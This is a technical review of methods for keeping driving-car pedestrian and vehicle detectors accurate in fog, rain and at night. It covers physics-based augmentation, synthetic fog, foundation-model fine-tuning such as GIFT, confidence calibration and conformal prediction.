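Stylised training gains 1.8 points on corrupted images and loses 5.9 on clean ones. Its average score over a mixture of both beats that of plain training only when at least 77% of the images are corrupted. AugMix gains 2.7 points on corrupted images and loses 2.7 on clean ones, so it breaks even at 50%. Few services drive in conditions that bad half the time. OA-DG avoids the trade-off, but a detector trained with it still loses half its clean score under corruption. A frozen vision foundation model reaches an mPC of 29.3% in the same comparison, so augmentation is no longer the strongest single remedy on this benchmark.

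### Does modelling the atmosphere help?

*PhysAug* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its augmentations on how light reaches a camera, rather than on random operations unrelated to weather. Light from the scene arrives weakened and uneven, particles block or reflect some of it, and the air adds stray light. PhysAug imitates the uneven light by passing a small random filter over the image. For the particles, it adds wave patterns in which a separate random number scales each pixel, and for the stray light it adds a faint haze.

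PhysAug scores an mPC of 22.6% on Cityscapes-C, 0.8 points above OA-DG, with a clean score of 42.6%. This lead is weaker evidence for the method's physics than it first appears, because it comes entirely from the three kinds of noise, where PhysAug averages 14.4% and OA-DG 9.1%. On the other twelve corruptions, OA-DG is slightly ahead, at 25.0% against 24.5%, and on fog it leads by 38.4% to 35.3%. PhysAug probably gains most on noise because scaling every pixel by its own random number produces something very like noise.

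PhysAug's haze also follows physics only loosely. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but PhysAug uses a random value in place of the distance to the scene in the formula. When Xu and colleagues removed the haze, mPC fell by only 0.4 points.

PhysAug's reported results are better on the Diverse Weather Dataset. Trained on clear daytime images, it averages 37.5% across clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and fog, compared with 31.8% for OA-DG and 35.5% for DivAlign, another method that combines varied augmentation with a consistency loss. The paper claims a gain of 7.3 points over a baseline of 30.2%, but the four baseline scores it lists average 28.6%, which would make the gain 8.9 points.

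A later comparison by other researchers is less favourable to PhysAug. In *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained the same methods on clear days and clear nights together, then tested them on fog and the two kinds of rain. DivAlign scored 32.7%, PhysAug 32.4% and OA-DG 28.9%. In PhysAug's own paper, the averages for those three conditions are 33.1% for DivAlign and 35.0% for PhysAug. Lee, Kwon and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored 34.4%, but had no obvious reason to favour DivAlign over PhysAug. They used a smaller backbone and more training data, so their result doesn't refute the original one, but it suggests that PhysAug's lead depends on the set-up.

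The score for rain at night is the most relevant one for the taxi service kept off wet streets at night. PhysAug raises that score from 14.6% to 23.1%, a large relative improvement, but the same detector scores 60.2% on clear days. Augmentation alone would not justify lifting the service's restriction.

### Adding fog by formula

Fog is the kind of bad weather that developers can most easily calculate. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard optical model to create the Foggy Cityscapes images mentioned earlier:

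$$I=Jt+A(1-t)\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

*J* is a pixel's brightness in clear air, *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, and *I* is the brightness the camera records. The transmission *t* is the share of direct light that reaches the camera over the distance *d*. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which *t* falls to 5%, so the fog's thickness *β* is 2.996 divided by the visibility in metres. For a visibility of 150 metres, *β* is about 0.02 per metre.

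At 45 metres, about 41% of a pedestrian's direct light then reaches the camera, the same share as for contrast earlier. Suppose the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the wall just behind them has a brightness of 120. If the fog's brightness is 200, the coat becomes 0.41 × 40 + 0.59 × 200, or about 135, and the wall becomes about 167. The fog has reduced the difference between them from 80 to 33. The box from the clear image still fits because the pedestrian has not moved.

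The formula assumes that fog is equally thick everywhere, whereas real fog drifts in patches. It also uses a single value of *A* for the whole image, which Sakaridis and colleagues say is generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them. The formula doesn't model water on the lens or remove shadows already in the photograph. Sunlit streets with hard shadows made unconvincing foggy scenes, so Sakaridis and colleagues kept mainly overcast scenes for their high-quality set. Their checks left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled images.

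Distance estimates are another source of error. Foggy Cityscapes estimates distance by comparing the left and right images of a stereo camera, which leaves holes and mistakes that the software has to repair. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids this by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where distances are known exactly. It also points out that datasets commonly record depth straight ahead of the camera instead of distance along the line of sight. A person at a depth of 30 metres but 45 degrees to the side is 42 metres away. If depth were used as the distance, the simulated fog would let through 55% of the person's direct light instead of 43%.

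This imperfect fog still helped on real images. Sakaridis and colleagues took a segmentation model trained on clear weather, trained it further on 498 artificially foggy images, and tested it on 101 real foggy ones. Its mean overlap with the correct labels rose from 34.9% to 37.8%. A cruder method of filling in missing distances gave a smaller gain, to 36.2%, as did thicker fog with a *β* of 0.02, to 36.1%. Like the earlier segmentation results, these apply to detectors only by analogy.

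Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tested detectors trained on 270,000 Waymo images. To create the fog, they estimated distances from single images with a neural network and chose a more neutral fog colour. In 440 comparisons, people preferred their fog to that of an established method 93% of the time. Detectors trained on a mix of fog thicknesses needed 25% fewer images to match those trained on a fixed thickness. This is consistent with Sakaridis and colleagues' earlier finding that segmentation models trained on one thickness coped with thinner artificial fog but did worse in thicker fog.

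The gain on real fog was much smaller than one might expect from the preference for the images. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on artificial fog, then continued training on real fog. With the usual settings, this did worse than training on real fog alone, because the detectors retained patterns they had learned from the artificial images. Raising the learning rate tenfold in the second stage made it better than real fog alone, by up to 1.2 points of mean average precision (mAP). That figure comes from the best of several settings, so a developer should expect less.

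### Simulated streets

A simulator generates the street as well as the weather. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses the CARLA simulator to record 666 scenes of 20 seconds each. Every scene comes in clear air and with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, so researchers can vary only the fog in a test. The simulator provides the position and size of each vehicle, so nobody has to draw bounding boxes by hand.

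Automatic labelling requires a rule for which vehicles count as visible, or it would label cars hidden behind buildings. FogDrive labels a vehicle if it is within 100 metres and at least five simulated laser points hit it in clear air. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against a separate pixel-by-pixel record and found that they covered at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres and 88% overall.

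All four versions of a scene share the same labels, so in thick fog some boxes mark objects that are no longer visible. With 50-metre visibility, *β* is 0.06, and a car 90 metres away keeps 0.5% of its contrast. A difference of 200 brightness levels shrinks to less than one level, which an ordinary image file can't record. Developers could calculate each object's remaining contrast and remove the labels of objects below a limit. They would also have to exclude those objects from the test so that a detector isn't penalised for reporting one.

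FogDrive's training and test scenes come from the same six simulated towns and use the same fog formula. Panwar and colleagues find that training on several thicknesses of fog improves detection, and that training directly on foggy images works better than first removing the fog with software. These comparisons are useful for judging methods, but they don't show how well a detector would work on real roads, because it can do well by learning how the CARLA simulator draws cars. The dataset also contains no pedestrians. Radar helped at every thickness of fog, but this finding partly restates an assumption, because the simulated radar is unaffected by fog. Fog affects real radar very little, so the assumption is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it.

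The Diverse Weather Dataset has a milder form of this circularity. According to Lee, Hong and colleagues, it draws on Foggy Cityscapes as well as real recordings, so a test assumed to use real fog may partly use artificial fog.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues added Synscapes, a set of computer-generated street scenes, to real training images from Cityscapes and a collection of everyday photographs. They did not create Synscapes, so this is an independent check of its value. The plain detector's score on real American daytime images rose from 34.1% to 34.9%. Training on labelled images from the target dataset gave 53.3%, so the synthetic scenes closed about 4% of the gap.

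Synscapes helped more when the detector could also learn from unlabelled images of the target roads, raising the score of Lee, Kwon and colleagues' own method from 43.9% to 46.7%. This result supports the usual advice to mix synthetic and real data, although training on the unlabelled images counts as domain adaptation and requires recordings from the target roads.

Simulation has had better results with vehicles. Sakaridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a vehicle detector trained only on a very large number of synthetic images could outperform the same detector trained on Cityscapes. Real images also have a domain gap when they come from a different place than the test images, and variety in synthetic images can sometimes make up for their artificial look. The result is less encouraging for pedestrian detection, because people's clothes, posture and movement are harder to simulate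 than a car body.

### Translated and generated images

Image translation uses a neural network to change the weather or light in a photograph of a real street, while keeping the scene itself. The new image uses the original photograph's labels. Hardly any photographs show identical traffic in both sun and fog, so developers usually train the network on unmatched collections of each. One part of the network produces foggy images, and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Mohamed and Huang describe a single network of this kind that covers seven weather conditions.

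This training rewards the network for producing images that look like the foggy collection, but does not penalise it for removing a small pedestrian. Real foggy images often contain fewer people than clear ones because fog tends to empty the streets, so the network can make its output more typical by erasing people. If it erases 5% of the people in a dataset with 20,000 labelled pedestrians, the detector trains on 1,000 empty boxes. The network may also add people who have no label, which teaches the detector to ignore them.

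Developers can add a second network trained to reconstruct the original photograph from the translated one, which discourages large changes. They can also run a detector on both images and have annotators inspect every box where the results differ. This check is weakest for faint, distant people, whom the detector may miss even when they are still in the image.

Stylised training, a crude technique related to image translation, has brought only small gains on real roads. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, it helped far more with artificial corruptions than with real rain, snow and darkness. More realistic translation might do better, but it needs the same kind of test.

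Generative driving models produce whole scenes as video. The 
most useful kind for detection lets a developer supply a road layout, boxes for the road users and a description such as "heavy snow at night", then generates video to match. The boxes then serve as labels. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, released in 2025, works this way, and the company's researchers report that adding its videos to real training data improved 3D object detection. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, generates camera and lidar data together. Waymo presented it mainly as a way to simulate rare situations for its driving software, rather than to train detectors.

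Both accounts come from the developers. A convincing video is also weak evidence that the data will be useful for training. Panwar and colleagues found that standard measures of image quality poorly predicted which fog-removal software would help a detector. People's preference for Mohamed and Huang's fog was far stronger than its effect on accuracy. A video-generating model may also draw a pedestrian half a metre outside the box it was given, or turn a wheelchair user into a cyclist.

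An independent test would train the same detector on the same real images, several times with the generated scenes and several times without. It would then compare miss rates on real recordings of rain, snow and night driving from a city that neither the detector nor the generative model had trained on. Adding ordinary augmentation to the runs without generated scenes would make the comparison fairer, since it is an alternative that requires far fewer resources.

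## Training choices that help detectors transfer

The order of the training images affects how well a detector transfers. Hasan and colleagues got their best results in cities that were not in the training data by training first on a large, mixed collection of images of people and then on street images.

### Broad data first, street images last

Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN, the detector that did best in their cross-dataset tests, on Wider Pedestrian, then fine-tuned it on daytime images from EuroCity Persons. The table gives log-average miss rate (LAMR) in per cent, where lower is better. "Heavily occluded" means 20% to 65% visible, and "small" means 50 to 75 pixels tall.

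| Training data | CityPersons, reasonable | CityPersons, heavily occluded | Caltech, reasonable | Caltech, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons only | 10.9 | 40.9 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Wider Pedestrian only | 16.0 | 57.4 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3 | 40.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7 | 37.7 | 2.5 | 9.9 |

A detector trained only on Wider Pedestrian works well on Caltech and badly on CityPersons, while one trained only on EuroCity Persons does the opposite. Training on one dataset and then the other beats both on the "reasonable" subset of each test set. On Caltech, the improvement over EuroCity Persons alone is confined to people who appear taller in the image and are mostly in view. This is useful because taller figures are usually nearer the vehicle, but detection did not improve for small or heavily occluded people (31.0%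 against 29.9% for the heavily occluded).

Hasan and colleagues found that training on datasets in sequence worked better than merging them. Their detector scored 10.9% on CityPersons (lower is better) when trained on a merged set of Wider Pedestrian, CrowdHuman and EuroCity Persons, and 9.7% when trained on the first two and then on EuroCity Persons. EuroCity Persons supplies only 17% of the merged images, so the merged loss mostly reflects images from the web and surveillance cameras. In sequential training, the last stage minimises the loss on street images alone, starting from features learned on broader data. Repeating the street images more often in the merged set might work just as well, but Hasan and colleagues report no such test.

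Chance may also explain part of the 1.2-point difference. Feifel and colleagues' confidence intervals for repeated runs imply that single runs of the same design typically vary by 0.2 to 0.7 points. If each of these scores comes from a single run, the advantage of the sequence is likely but not certain.

Merging training data from different sources sometimes makes a detector less accurate. Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained a detector on BDD100K images and tested it on images from dawn and dusk. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 42.8% after training on daytime images, 32.9% after training on night images, and 36.1% after training on both. Adding the night images lowered mAP by 6.7 points, even though they ought to help at dusk. The researchers attribute such losses to differences between the sources, which make it hard for a network to learn features that suit all of them.

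The night images were still useful in combination with others. Training on day, night and labelled dawn and dusk images together gave 50.8%, compared with 43.0% for dawn and dusk images alone. Developers therefore can't assume that adding images from one condition to the training set will help in neighbouring conditions, and have to test each addition.

### Features that do not give away the domain

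One response to this interference is to make the detector's features look alike in every domain. Domain-adversarial training does so with an extra network, the discriminator, which receives the features of an image and guesses which dataset the image came from. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) writes the contest between the two networks as

$$\max_F\;\min_h\;\mathrm{err}\big(h(F(x)),\,d\big)$$

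where *F* extracts features from the image *x*, *h* is the discriminator and *d* is the true domain. Training adjusts *h* to reduce its error and *F* to increase it. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between the two flips the sign of each correction on its way back to *F*. The detector also has to keep its ordinary detection loss low, so it can't simply output noise. If two domains are equally common and their features become indistinguishable, the discriminator is right half the time and its loss settles at ln 2, or 0.69.

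The method can also remove information that the detector needs. Suppose 90% of city-centre images contain a pedestrian, compared with 10% of motorway images. The discriminator could then identify the domain correctly 90% of the time from the presence or absence of a pedestrian alone. To prevent this, the feature extractor would have to remove evidence of pedestrians from the features.

Measured results for domain-adversarial training are mixed. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* compares it with plain training on the same data. The adversarial detector did worse when Cityscapes was the unseen target, at 35.6% mAP against 37.2% for plain training, and slightly better when the target was BDD100K, at 25.1% against 24.8%.

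According to the paper, one domain label per dataset is too coarse. For example, a dataset in which most cars are white can teach a detector that cars are white, and a discriminator that only compares datasets won't pick up this bias. The proposed method clusters similar features and treats each cluster as a separate domain. This raised the Cityscapes score to 42.3%, but about 60% of the gain over plain training came from one class, trains, whose score rose from 5.4% to 30.7%. The score for people rose by 2.1 points and the score for cars by 0.2. The training data also included Foggy Cityscapes, which shows the same cities, so Cityscapes was hardly an unfamiliar target. On BDD100K, a fairer test, the score for people rose from 29.7% to 34.6%, while the score for cars fell from 41.5% to 40.2%.

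Lee, Kwon and colleagues use depth maps instead of adversarial training. A ready-made network estimates a depth map from each image, and the map varies less with light and colour than the image does. A second branch of the detector uses the map to propose where objects might be. This branch runs only in training, so the finished detector is no slower. In their test at dawn and dusk, where the detector could also learn from unlabelled target images, the method raised mAP from 47.7% to 49.7%.

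Adversarial training needs at least two domains to compare. For training on a single domain, Wu and Deng proposed cyclic-disentangled self-distillation in 2022. The network splits its features into two parts, one meant to hold what all conditions share, such as the shape of a car, and the other what is specific to the training images, such as their lighting. An additional loss then pulls the network's other features towards the shared part, so the network in effect learns from itself.

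On the Diverse Weather Dataset, this method averages 28.7% over fog, rain at dusk, rain at night and clear nights. Its gain over plain Faster R-CNN depends on how well that detector was trained. *Simulating Distribution Dynamics* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 26.2% for plain Faster R-CNN, which makes the gain 2.5 points. *GIFT* reports 27.9% for a better-trained Faster R-CNN, which reduces the gain to 0.8 points.

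A 2020 study of image classifiers by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already found the same pattern. They built DomainBed, a test suite that gave many domain generalisation methods the same datasets and tuning effort. Carefully tuned plain training matched or nearly matched all of them. Classifiers don't predict bounding boxes, so the finding doesn't rule out gains in detection, but a new method still needs to be compared with an equally well-tuned baseline.

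Newer methods for a single domain show larger gains. Zhang and colleagues imitate gradual changes in conditions by blurring and disturbing the network's early features in up to eight steps. A consistency loss then keeps each object recognisable:

$$L_{\text{intra}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|P_i-\hat P_i\right\|^2$$

Here *P_i* is the list of numbers describing object *i* before the disturbance, and *P̂_i* is the list afterwards. A second loss keeps the descriptions of different objects apart, because the first loss would be zero if every object had the same description.

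In tests, disturbing the features alone raised the average across the four conditions from 27.3% to 28.5%, and adding the two losses raised it to 32.6%. The complete method, which also learns how to adjust the disturbed features, reached 37.1%.

The backbone mattered even more. With the same method, a small ResNet averaged 28.2%, a larger one 37.1% and a Swin Transformer 44.9%. Swin had not helped pedestrian detectors transfer between datasets, but its large effect in bad weather suggests examining what a backbone has learned before it is trained on driving images.

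### Starting from a vision foundation model

A vision foundation model is a large network that is pretrained on a very broad collection of images and reused for many tasks. DINOv2, the most important one here, was trained without labels, mostly on web images. The simplest way to use it is to freeze it, leaving its parameters unchanged and training only the detection head on top.

The next table shows mAP in per cent on the Diverse Weather Dataset for detectors trained only on clear days. All scores come from *GIFT* except those for Zhang and colleagues' method. The "newer head" is a transformer-based design.

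| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Clear night | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 | 27.9 |
| G-NAS | 56.1 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 17.4 | 45.0 | 33.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger ResNet | 58.4 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 24.3 | 43.1 | 37.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Swin | 64.2 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 33.4 | 53.1 | 44.9 |
| Frozen DINOv2, newer head | 71.2 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 42.6 | 59.5 | 54.1 |
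| Cauvis, newer head | 73.7 | 56.5 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| GIFT, newer head | 76.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 63.3 | 59.4 |

In GIFT's own comparison, GIFT beats G-NAS, the best method without a foundation model, by 26 points. It beats Cauvis, which also builds on DINOv2, by only 1.9 points.

Replacing the older backbone with frozen DINOv2 accounts for about three-quarters of the total gain of 31.5 points and requires no new training method. With the Faster R-CNN head, this swap raises the mean from 27.9% to 52.1%. The newer head adds 2 points and GIFT's fine-tuning another 5.3. The swap changes the network's size and design as well as its pretraining, but size is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain, since SAM-Huge, another foundation model in the same tests, averages only 46.2% when frozen.

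The gain extends to detecting people at night. Plain Faster R-CNN scores 50.6% on people on clear days and 36.3% on clear nights. This is a relative drop of 28%, close to the 30% estimated earlier for detectors trained on daytime data. GIFT with the newer head falls from 80.7% to 72.6%, a relative drop of 10%.

Detection in rain at night remains hard. With the Faster R-CNN head, the combined score for people, riders and bicycles is 9.0% with plain training, 34.6% with frozen DINOv2 and 36.8% with GIFT. GIFT's score is about four times that of plain training, but nearly all of the gain comes from the frozen model, and the score is still too low for the taxi service to resume driving on wet streets after dark.

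### Fine-tuning with reflections

Freezing a foundation model wastes some of its potential because its features were not trained for drawing boxes around cars. Adjusting all of its parameters on one set of clear-day images can fit the features too closely to those images and make them less general. *GIFT* tries to adapt the features while preserving their geometry, meaning the lengths of the vectors inside the network and the angles between them.

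The tool is the Householder reflection, a mirror operation defined by a vector *v* of length 1:

$$H=I-2vv^{\top}\qquad H^{\top}H=I$$

In two dimensions, *v* = (0.71, −0.71) swaps the coordinates, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). A second vector, (2, 0), becomes (0, 2). Neither vector has changed length, and the angle between them is the same. GIFT multiplies six such reflections into one matrix *R* and applies it to the weights *W* of DINOv2's attention layers, which determine how each patch of the image draws on the others. It does this in the last 16 blocks of the network. The new weights are

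$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\mu\,g\odot(RW-W)+\lambda SW$$

The original weights *W* stay frozen. Training adjusts the reflections, the gate *g* and number *μ* that control how far the weights move towards their reflected version, and a scaling term *λS* that strengthens or weakens individual channels. The method has about half a million trainable parameters, compared with 2.8 million in LoRA, a common method of limited fine-tuning.

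The formula doesn't always preserve the geometry. If the gate stops halfway between the original and the reflection above, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both become (2, 2), so two distinct features become identical. The paper describes the result as controlled reweighting rather than strict preservation.

Its tests on Cityscapes-C, the street images with artificial corruptions, also suggest that preserving geometry explains only part of the gain. Frozen DINOv2 has a mean performance under corruption (mPC) of 29.3%, and the full method reaches 43.5%. Pure reflection, the step that strictly preserves geometry, raises mPC to 34.2%, which is 4.9 of the 14.2 points gained. Allowing partial movement and adding the gate raise it to 37.6%, and channel scaling accounts for the rest. On Diverse Weather, the reflection branch alone raised the mean from 54.1% to 58.6%, more than scaling alone, which raised it to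 56.9%.

The paper also measures how much each fine-tuning method disturbs the angles in the features. GIFT disturbs them least (0.051), followed by LoRA (0.085) and Cauvis (0.13). Preserving the angles does not fully explain why a detector transfers, because Cauvis scores higher than LoRA on Diverse Weather (57.5% against 54.9%). GIFT may work well partly because it has few parameters to overfit with.

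Most of GIFT's gain over frozen DINOv2 on Cityscapes-C comes from higher accuracy in all conditions. GIFT scores 62.7% on clean images and keeps 69% of that score under corruption, while the frozen model scores 44.0% and keeps 67%. OA-DG, the object-aware augmentation method, keeps 50%. If GIFT had kept only 67%, its mean score under corruption (mPC) would still be nearly 42%. Better detection in clean images therefore accounts for about 88% of the gain, and the rest comes from losing a smaller share of the score when the images get worse. Both help a car, but only the smaller loss is an improvement in robustness. At the highest severity of the three noise corruptions, GIFT scores between 0.0% and 0.6%, so it detects almost nothing.

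The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how it chose its settings. It compares different numbers of reflections and trainable blocks by their scores in the four target conditions, and says it adopted the defaults based on those results. But according to a footnote, all configurations were fixed beforehand without using target data. If the first account is right, this is the accidental use of target data described at the start of the report. The scores level off around the chosen values, so any resulting bias is probably small.

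### Has the model already seen the "unseen" weather?

Rain at night may not be an unseen domain for a detector whose backbone was pretrained on a vast collection of web images. Some of those images almost certainly show wet streets after dark, and a few may come from the driving datasets used for testing. A detector built on a foundation model might therefore do well because the conditions are familiar, in which case its score would be weak evidence of how it performs in conditions absent from all its training data.

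Familiarity with common conditions is useful to a developer. If a detector works in rain because its network saw rain in pretraining, pedestrians are no less safe, provided that the rain on the road is similar. DINOv2 also learned without labels, so it never saw the correct boxes for the test images. Pretraining is less likely to help with a dust storm or an unusual sensor. *GIFT* acknowledges that its benefit may shrink on infrared images, which look very different from the photographs used in pretraining.

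Results on artificial corruptions give some evidence that exposure to similar images is not the whole explanation. Few photographs on the web contain heavy impulse noise, yet frozen DINOv2 raises the score on images with this noise from 1.1% to 13.5%.

The choice of foundation model also makes a large difference. Frozen SAM-Huge scores nearly as high as frozen DINOv2 on clear days (69.7% against 71.2%) but much lower in rain at night (28.8% against 42.6%). The models differ in both pretraining images and pretraining task, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. On average, frozen DINOv2 scores higher (54.1%) than SAM-Huge does even after GIFT's fine-tuning (49.7%). Testing several foundation models in the conditions that matter may therefore help more than refining the fine-tuning of one.

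Lee, Kwon and colleagues state that their backbone's pretraining images do not overlap with any of their target datasets. The backbone therefore cannot have memorised the test images, but its pretraining images may still show similar weather. A stricter test would use recordings made after the pretraining data was collected, with a new camera and in a place with few photographs online. Researchers could then see whether the backbone's advantage over an ordinary one shrinks as conditions become less common in the pretraining data.

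### Five images a second

GIFT processes 5.21 images a second on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020, so each image takes 0.19 seconds. If a child steps out just after the camera has taken a frame, the system may wait 0.19 seconds for the next one and need another 0.19 to process it. The total of 0.38 seconds is almost all of the 0.4 seconds that the braking formula allows for processing, and the tracker and planner still have to run. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.3 metres in 0.38 seconds.

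The published detector's low speed is a serious objection to putting it in a car, but a weaker objection to the approach, because research code is often slow for reasons unrelated to the method. Zhang and colleagues report 4.7 images a second for plain Faster R-CNN. Lee, Kwon and colleagues report about 24 a second (42 milliseconds an image) for a Faster R-CNN that needs the same nominal amount of computation, on a graphics card of the same generation. Engineers can also remove GIFT's additions after training, since *W_new* is an ordinary matrix that they can calculate once and store. The large backbone would then account for nearly all the remaining computation.

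Engineers can further reduce the computation needed in the vehicle by training a small detector to reproduce the large one's outputs, a method called distillation. They can also run the large model overnight on recorded drives to generate proposed labels for the small model's training data. With either method, the large model doesn't have to run in the vehicle.

Small networks can gain a lot from good pretraining. Hasan and colleagues used MobileNet, a backbone designed for phones and embedded computers, in Cascade R-CNN. Trained only on EuroCity Persons, this detector had a LAMR of 19.1% on CityPersons, far worse than the 10.9% with a larger backbone. Pretraining on Wider Pedestrian first lowered the LAMR to 11.4% with MobileNet and 9.7% with the larger backbone, reducing the gap from 8.2 points to 1.7.

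That experiment didn't use a foundation model or test bad weather, so it doesn't show that a small copy of GIFT would still work in rain at night. Developers have to test the compressed detector that will run in the car in those conditions, because the large model's scores don't apply to it.

### Driving models trained end to end

Some developers train one network for the whole driving task. This end-to-end model takes in camera images and returns the path the car should follow, and training adjusts every part of the model to improve that path. Many recent versions build on large models pretrained on images and text, which developers hope will cover rare situations missing from driving data.

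NVIDIA presented Alpamayo-R1 in 2025 as a model for rare cases. It writes a short explanation of the situation before planning a path. The company reported planning accuracy up to 12% better in difficult cases than that of a version that only predicts the path. This best-case figure from the developer measures the quality of the paths, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians the model misses in a new city.

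An end-to-end driving model's design determines whether evaluators can measure how often it misses road users. Waymo's EMMA, a 2024 research model based on Google's Gemini, can output boxes around road users as well as a path. In December 2025, Waymo described a later foundation model that is also trainable end to end but produces objects and road features as explicit outputs. Evaluators can calculate a miss rate for these outputs in the usual way.

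The miss rate may be a weaker guide to how the car will behave with an end-to-end model than with a conventional system, where the planner depends on the boxes it receives. An end-to-end model may plan the path using internal features that never become boxes. The car might brake for a pedestrian for whom the model returned no box, or drive on even though the model returned a correct one.

If a model outputs only a path, testers can train a small detection head on its frozen internal features. If the head detects a pedestrian, the information is present in the network, but the planning part may not use it. A more direct test is to add a pedestrian to a simulated scene and see whether the path changes. Testers need to keep the rest of the scene unchanged, because a car that slows near a crossing may be reacting to brake lights ahead rather than to the pedestrian.

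## Confidence scores, extra sensors and fallback in unfamiliar conditions

None of the training methods described so far makes a detector find everyone in rain at night. A car that may meet such conditions therefore needs a way to recognise when its detector has become unreliable. The planner could slow the car when the confidence scores attached to the detector's boxes fall, but a missed pedestrian or vehicle, which is the most dangerous error, has no box and therefore no score.

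### What calibration measures

Calibration is the agreement between a detector's scores and how often its boxes are correct. If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the boxes it scores at 0.8 surround a real object. Planners need this agreement to weigh risks. If hitting a person is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability *p* of a person ahead is above about 1%, the point at which 100*p* exceeds 1 − *p*. If the detector gives a score of 0.005 to boxes that are correct 5% of the time, that planner would drive on when it should brake.

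The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the *N* boxes into *M* bins by score, then compare the average score in each bin, conf, with the share of its boxes that are correct, acc:

$$ECE=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |*B_m*| is the number of boxes in bin *m*. If the boxes in a bin have an average score of 0.9 and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 0.2. A smaller gap means the scores are better calibrated.

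Mahin and colleagues calculated ECE for their five detectors, which were trained on data from clear days in the United States and tested in bad weather and at night. The table shows the ECE for three of these detectors and the share of labelled people each one found.

| Detector | ECE, clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | People found, clear | People found, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
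| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 55% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 | 59% | 39% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 | 55% | 31% |

YOLO11m's expected calibration error (ECE) was a third lower at night than in clear daylight, while its mAP fell by more than half. This can happen because ECE covers only the boxes a detector returns, not the objects it misses. For example, a detector shown 100 pedestrians by day might return 60 boxes, all scored 0.9, of which 54 are correct. Shown 100 pedestrians at night, it might return 30 boxes, all scored 0.9, of which 27 are correct. Its ECE is zero both times because 90% of the boxes are correct, but it misses 46 pedestrians by day and 73 at night.

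A low ECE can also hide overconfidence in the boxes the planner acts on. Many detectors return thousands of boxes with scores near zero, nearly all of them wrong. If 9,000 boxes have an average score of 0.01 and 0.5% of them are correct, the gap between score and accuracy is only 0.005. If the detector also returns 1,000 boxes with an average score of 0.8, of which 60% are correct, the ECE is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.025. The planner acts on the second group, whose scores are on average 20 percentage points too high. Comparing ECE between detectors therefore means little unless evaluators discard boxes below the same low score for every detector.

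The measure is still useful as a warning about the other two detectors. Faster R-CNN's confidence scores differ from its accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points in clear weather and 28 in rain, so a planner shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

Developers can often repair such scores with temperature scaling. The detector's raw output *z* becomes a score through the logistic function *σ*, and developers divide *z* by a number *T* that they fit on labelled images:

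$$p=\sigma(z/T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

With a temperature of *T* = 2, a confidence score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Using a single *T* ranks the boxes in the same order as before, so it leaves average precision unchanged and finds no additional pedestrians. A *T* fitted on daytime images may also be wrong at night.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction goes further than calibration by attaching a guarantee to a detector's output. It treats the detector as a black box and needs only a set of labelled images that the detector did not train on. For box positions, it works as follows:

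1. Developers run the detector on these calibration images and match its boxes to the labelled people.
2. For each of the *n* matched people, they record the error *s*, the largest distance in pixels by which the true box sticks out of the predicted one on any side.
3. They choose an acceptable failure rate *α*, sort the errors, and take the *k*-th smallest as the margin *q*.
4. In use, the software widens every box by *q* on each side.

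$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\qquad P(\text{true box lies inside widened box})\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 999 matched people and an *α* of 10%, the margin is the 900th smallest error. A margin of 12 pixels would correspond to 13 centimetres at 22 metres, with the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier.

If the next person comes from the same distribution as the calibration people, their error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. Errors tend to be larger at night, so a new error is more likely to be among the largest in a ranking of daytime errors, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

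Even with matching data, the 90% coverage is an average. If a tenth of the people appear at night, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night still averages 90%. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate margin for each condition, if they have enough labelled people in each.

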